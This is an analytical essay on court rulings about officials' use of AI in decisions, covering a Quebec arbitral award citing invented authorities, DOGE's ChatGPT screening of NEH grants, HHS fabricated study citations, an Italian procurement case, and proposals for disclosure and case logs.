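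In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), Judge Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award and gave the parties 60 days to choose another arbitrator. He could annul it only on grounds listed in Quebec's code of civil procedure, which include neither mistakes of law nor the use of AI. The claimants therefore argued that the arbitrator had violated the agreed procedure by handing over part of his decision to AI.

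Sheehan accepted this. People who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision, and he regarded writing the reasons as part of deciding, because trying to justify a first impression often shows that it is wrong. An arbitrator may use researchers, clerks and translation aids, but must remain in control of the drafting. Since every authority the arbitrator relied on was invented, the arbitrator had probably delegated his power to decide and failed to check the result. The breach had probably affected the outcome too, because a proper check might have led him to reconsider.

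The inference about delegation is the weakest part of the argument. Invented authorities prove that nobody checked them, but the arbitrator may still have reached the conclusion himself, deciding at the hearing that the claim was late and then asking a model to find support. The judgment doesn't mention a prompt or any testimony from him. For Sheehan, who reached the conclusion might have made little difference. Blake (2026), in *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, reads the ruling as adding AI to the list of those to whom a decision-maker may not delegate the writing of reasons. If that is right, an official who types "refuse, no good excuse for the delay" and lets a model write the rest has a similar problem, even though the official made the decision.

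The arbitrator's conclusion may well have been correct. Sheehan rejected the claimants' other argument, that the 90-day limit unlawfully shortened the three years the law allows for a claim. He pointed out that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a contract requiring notice within 120 days. A new arbitrator could cite that real case and dismiss the claim again.

The use of AI was not itself the ground for annulment, according to Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator’s use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment*. Sheehan added that an award might survive if the arbitrator had used AI only slightly or on a minor point.

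### Why an official is in a different position

*Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, by the law firm Torkin Manes, treats the ruling as setting clear limits for administrative decision-makers as well. That goes further than the judge, Sheehan, who expressly left open what should happen in judicial review. He thought a court there might uphold a reasonable decision despite a breach of procedure.

An arbitrator's power comes from an agreement between people who picked that arbitrator for their expertise and gave up nearly all right to challenge the reasoning. Ines did not pick her official. A statute gives the power to decide her claim, often to a minister or agency that acts through staff, so her argument that one particular person must do all the work is weaker. But she can challenge the reasoning directly. If the authority relied on an invented ruling to refuse her claim, she could ask a court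 to annul the refusal because it misstated the law, without having to prove how the ruling got into the letter. The Quebec claimants needed the argument about delegation because a legal error was not enough.

Officials are also subject to a rule against delegation. Torkin Manes explains that Canadian law presumes a person who receives a power under a statute cannot pass it on. The presumption doesn't cover tasks that involve no significant discretion, and a statute can displace it expressly or by implication. Even then, the authority must give the delegate criteria that limit the decision. Under this rule, a model could probably average Ines's payslips, but it could not decide whether she had a good reason for applying late unless a statute allowed it and the authority set standards. An authority could write such standards into the prompt, but a model that follows them only nine times in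 ten is less constrained than the rule seems to require.

The health authority in the Osman case relied on two Federal Court rulings about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that Canadian immigration officers use to view visa applications. The applicants had argued that using Chinook was unfair, and lost. Sheehan replied that they lost because the evidence showed that an officer had made each decision. According to the immigration department, Chinook contains no AI and does not assess applications. The rulings suggest that an authority can defend an assisted decision if it has evidence of what its official did, which the arbitrator's award lacked.

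Sheehan's general remarks about AI are less reliable. He wrote that computer programs follow programmed logic towards a predetermined result and are therefore too rigid for discretionary decisions. That describes rule-based software, but a language model has nearly the opposite fault, since its answer can change from one run to the next. His decision doesn't depend on these remarks, but lawyers may quote them in later cases.

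### Fourteen hundred grants and one question

McMahon (2026) decided a much larger case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The endowment is a US federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. In March 2025, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body created to cut spending, began reviewing grants awarded under President Biden. Agency staff had already rated these grants by their connection to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), which President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding.

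One of the two, Justin Fox, wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated as unconnected. He gave ChatGPT each project's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The reply had to begin with yes or no, followed by an explanation in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

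ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, on the grounds that it would celebrate the culture of the period. It also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes and a project to digitise old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets from which he and Cavanaugh chose the grants to cancel. In early April they cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million.

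The letters carried the name of the agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald. He had asked the two men to spare projects whose listed rationale showed no link to DEI, but they refused. He did not know that ChatGPT had written rationales on the list. A version of the letter that McMahon reproduced refers to the president's agenda and the agency's priorities but not to DEI or ChatGPT, so a grantee could not have learned from it how DOGE had chosen the project.

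### Twenty-seven documents, then 3,700

The grantees sued in May 2025. The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, none of which explained how it had selected the grants. In December, McMahon held that the record must contain everything the decision-makers had considered, directly or indirectly, and ordered the government to produce the rest. It then produced about 3,700 more documents, which, together with sworn testimony, revealed the keyword searches, the use of ChatGPT and DOGE's role. Fox's spreadsheet contained the prompt and the answers, so the court had something close to a case log, although nobody had kept it for that purpose.

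In May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grantees on three grounds. The terminations had no legal basis, because Congress had given power over the grants to the agency's chair, not DOGE. They violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because the government had punished grantees for views it associated with DEI and for their perceived connection to Biden. They also violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because officials had selected projects for termination by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics.

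According to LCW's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*, the court permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations and ordered it to rescind the letters. The order protects a whole class of grantees, not only those who sued. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026) reported that the government also may not spend the money on something else. But Judge McMahon did not award money, and she noted that grantees who want to enforce a payment obligation might need a separate lawsuit in the Court of Federal Claims.

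### Would the grantees have won without ChatGPT?

The court would probably have ruled against the terminations even if ChatGPT had not been used. McMahon had already blocked them provisionally in 2025, before she knew any details about ChatGPT, because she thought the free-speech claim was likely to succeed. She was not yet persuaded that DOGE had acted without authority. Later documents changed her mind by showing that Fox and Cavanaugh had overruled McDonald, and reading every application themselves would not have given them any more authority.

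ChatGPT mattered most to the equal-protection claim, which the grantees added after obtaining the new documents. Its one-sentence rationales showed that it had flagged hundreds of projects because of a protected characteristic. For example, its rationale for flagging a documentary about an 1873 massacre of Black Americans was that the event had affected Black civil rights. Even for this claim, the grantees had other evidence. Fox had searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and he testified that he agreed with ChatGPT about the documentary because the film focused on a single race.

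The grantees also claimed that the terminations were arbitrary. This claim would have tested the use of ChatGPT more directly, because a court could have asked whether a one-line answer to an undefined question can ever be a reason for cancelling a grant. McMahon did not decide it, because the grantees had already won and recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear it. Her ruling leaves open whether an agency may sort files with a language model if it has the legal power to decide and applies a lawful criterion.

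McMahon did hold the government responsible for the model's output in this case. The government had argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE had selected it, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government could not name any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's answer.

This reasoning should also stop an authority from blaming its model if a complaint Ines once made counted against her. Her case would be somewhat harder, though, because nobody had asked the model to consider her complaint, whereas Fox put the unlawful criterion into his prompt. She might be unable to prove an intention to discriminate or retaliate, but she wouldn't need to if the court asked only whether an irrelevant matter influenced the decision.

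In *Pintarich*, the Australian tax office was not bound by its own letter because its official, Celantano, had reached no conclusion. In New York, the fact that McDonald had not really made the decisions helped to make them unlawful. The difference is that Pintarich wanted to keep what his letter gave him, while the grantees wanted to be rid of theirs.

### A health policy with missing studies

In 2026 the US health department changed the conditions of its grants for local programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy, to favour abstinence and what it called "body literacy". Several counties and two organisations sued. According to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper granted a preliminary injunction, which suspends the changes while the case continues.

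The department had cited public health studies in its calls for applications. Two of the seven articles appeared to be entirely invented, and three others were not in the journals named. Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He found that the government had not provided enough evidence for the changes, so they were "likely arbitrary and capricious", the standard American ground for setting aside an unreasoned decision.

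The problem was that the policy lacked evidence, despite Techdirt's headline, and Cooper did not need to establish why. A policy that cited five studies invented by an official would have been just as poorly supported. The case is therefore a better guide than the Quebec award to what Ines could do about an invented ruling in her refusal. However, it concerned a general policy, and the final judgment could differ because a preliminary injunction rests on what the claimants are likely to prove.

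### A suspicion in Marche

In a case before the Italian regional administrative court for Marche (TAR Marche, judgment 758 of 2026), a company challenged its exclusion by a public authority. The company could not point to invented references, but it argued that the report behind the exclusion was so illogical and generic that an undeclared AI system had probably helped to write it, without proper checking, and that this breached the reserve of humanity.

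The authority won. According to ANCI Marche, the work was only research and the company had not proved that anyone had used AI. ANCI Marche adds that the dispute concerned the authority's assessment of a competitor's reliability. Administrative courts usually leave such assessments largely to the authority, so the company might have lost even if it had proved AI use. It could still have argued that the report was illogical, whether or not anyone had used AI.

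Italian bidders now face stricter demands. *L'AI nelle gare BIM e la prova del controllo umano* (Furcolo, 2026) describes a standard tender document for architects and engineers that requires bidders to declare any use of AI in preparing their technical offer. Under Article 30 of the procurement code, the authority must publish a list of the automated tools it uses, and businesses have a right to know about automated decision-making that concerns them. But the list doesn't show whether a tool wrote a particular report, and the authority can reply that a report is not an automated decision.

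Law 132 gives a claimant a better argument, because it requires authorities to make their use of AI knowable and traceable even when the AI only supports a decision. A company in a similar position could argue that the authority must at least say, when asked, whether it used AI.

### What a suspicious letter proves

The Quebec claimants could prove their case from the text alone, but the Italian company could not. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a public body sends 1,000 refusals, of which officials wrote 300 with a language model and 700 without one. The letters written with a model are somewhat more likely to contain generic reasoning and much more likely to cite a legal authority that does not exist.

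| Sign in the letter | Letters written with a model | Letters written without one | Chance that a letter with this sign came from a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic reasoning | 180 of 300 | 280 of 700 | 39% |
| Invented authority | 6 of 300 | 1 of 700 | 86% |

In a civil case, a claimant normally has to show that something is more likely than not. The health authority in the Osman case argued that a court needs expert evidence to find that an arbitrator used AI. Quebec Superior Court Judge Sheehan disagreed and applied the ordinary standard. On these figures, a citation to an invented legal source is enough to show AI use under that standard, but generic prose isn't, because overworked officials write it too.

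But only six of the 300 model-written letters contain an invented authority. The other 294 recipients would have nothing to show a judge. Models that can search a legal database should invent fewer authorities, so claimants' best evidence will probably become rarer as the tools improve. A hidden cause, such as the complaint on Ines's record, could remain.

An invented authority can also come from somebody other than the decision-maker. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia appeals court set aside an order in a divorce case because the trial judge had relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. Daly, in a post on *Administrative Law Matters*, says the same problem can arise in tribunals, which may lawfully copy passages from a party's submissions. A decision that copies an invented authority is still badly reasoned, but the tribunal may never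 have used a model.

Staff may use a language model without telling the person who signs the decision. In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. That October, in reply to a senator's questions, one judge said an intern had used ChatGPT, and the other said a law clerk had used Perplexity, a similar tool. A claimant should therefore ask whether anyone who worked on the file used a model, because the official who signed the letter may truthfully say that they did not use one themselves.

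### If the authority had to declare it

At present, a person who suspects that a model helped write a decision usually has to prove it, but the authority has the evidence. Daly suggests that invented references, or other signs of AI, could justify making a decision-maker explain how they used it and hand over the prompts. Such disclosure would have helped in Quebec. If the arbitrator had typed in his conclusion and main grounds before asking for authorities, the prompts would have been good evidence that he had made the decision himself. The court might still have set aside the award because he hadn't checked the result. But Daly's proposal depends on visible signs of AI, so it offers little to the 294 people whose letters look normal.

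McMahon's order on the record applies more widely, because a prompt and its answer are plainly among the things an official considers. But the grantees got the documents only after showing that the first 27 did not explain the selection. Someone with a small benefit claim is unlikely to have lawyers who can spend months doing this.

Requiring authorities to state in the decision that they used a model would help most when the letter contains no obvious mistake. If the authority had told Ines that a language model used her application and contact history to draft the refusal to backdate her supplement, her lawyer would have known to ask for the case log and for a test with the complaint left out.

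A declaration of AI use would have to describe what the AI was used for. If an authority printed "we may use AI" on every letter, recipients would not learn whether or how it was used in their case. A Dutch district judge in Gelderland was more specific in a June 2024 ruling on a dispute between neighbours about shaded solar panels. The ruling disclosed that the judge had used ChatGPT to help estimate how long the panels would last and what electricity would cost. The neighbours could therefore see which figures to question, but apparently only after the judge had ruled.

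A duty to keep the case log would also shift the risk of missing evidence to the authority. The Consiglio di Stato already expects an authority to prove that its program follows the law, but this helps only people who know a program was used. If the authority had to declare the model and keep the log, a court could draw an adverse inference from a missing log, for instance that the official never opened Ines's letter. The authority would then have to produce other evidence of the official's actions, as the Canadian government did in the Chinook cases.

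Authorities also need a reason to disclose that they used a model, since disclosure invites questions. The French penalty for a missing notice doesn't cover assisted decisions, so an authority may be better off not disclosing its use of a drafting tool.

If an official secretly pastes a file into a private chatbot, there will be no declaration or log, and the authority may deny in good faith that anyone used a model. Daly suggests making officials write decisions on computers that cannot reach such tools, or giving them an internal system that watermarks its text, for example with a statistical pattern in word choice that a program can detect later. Officials could still get around a block on work computers by photographing a payslip with a phone and uploading it to a chatbot. Rewriting the text makes a watermark harder to detect, and a watermark would not show whether the official had decided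 before asking for a draft.
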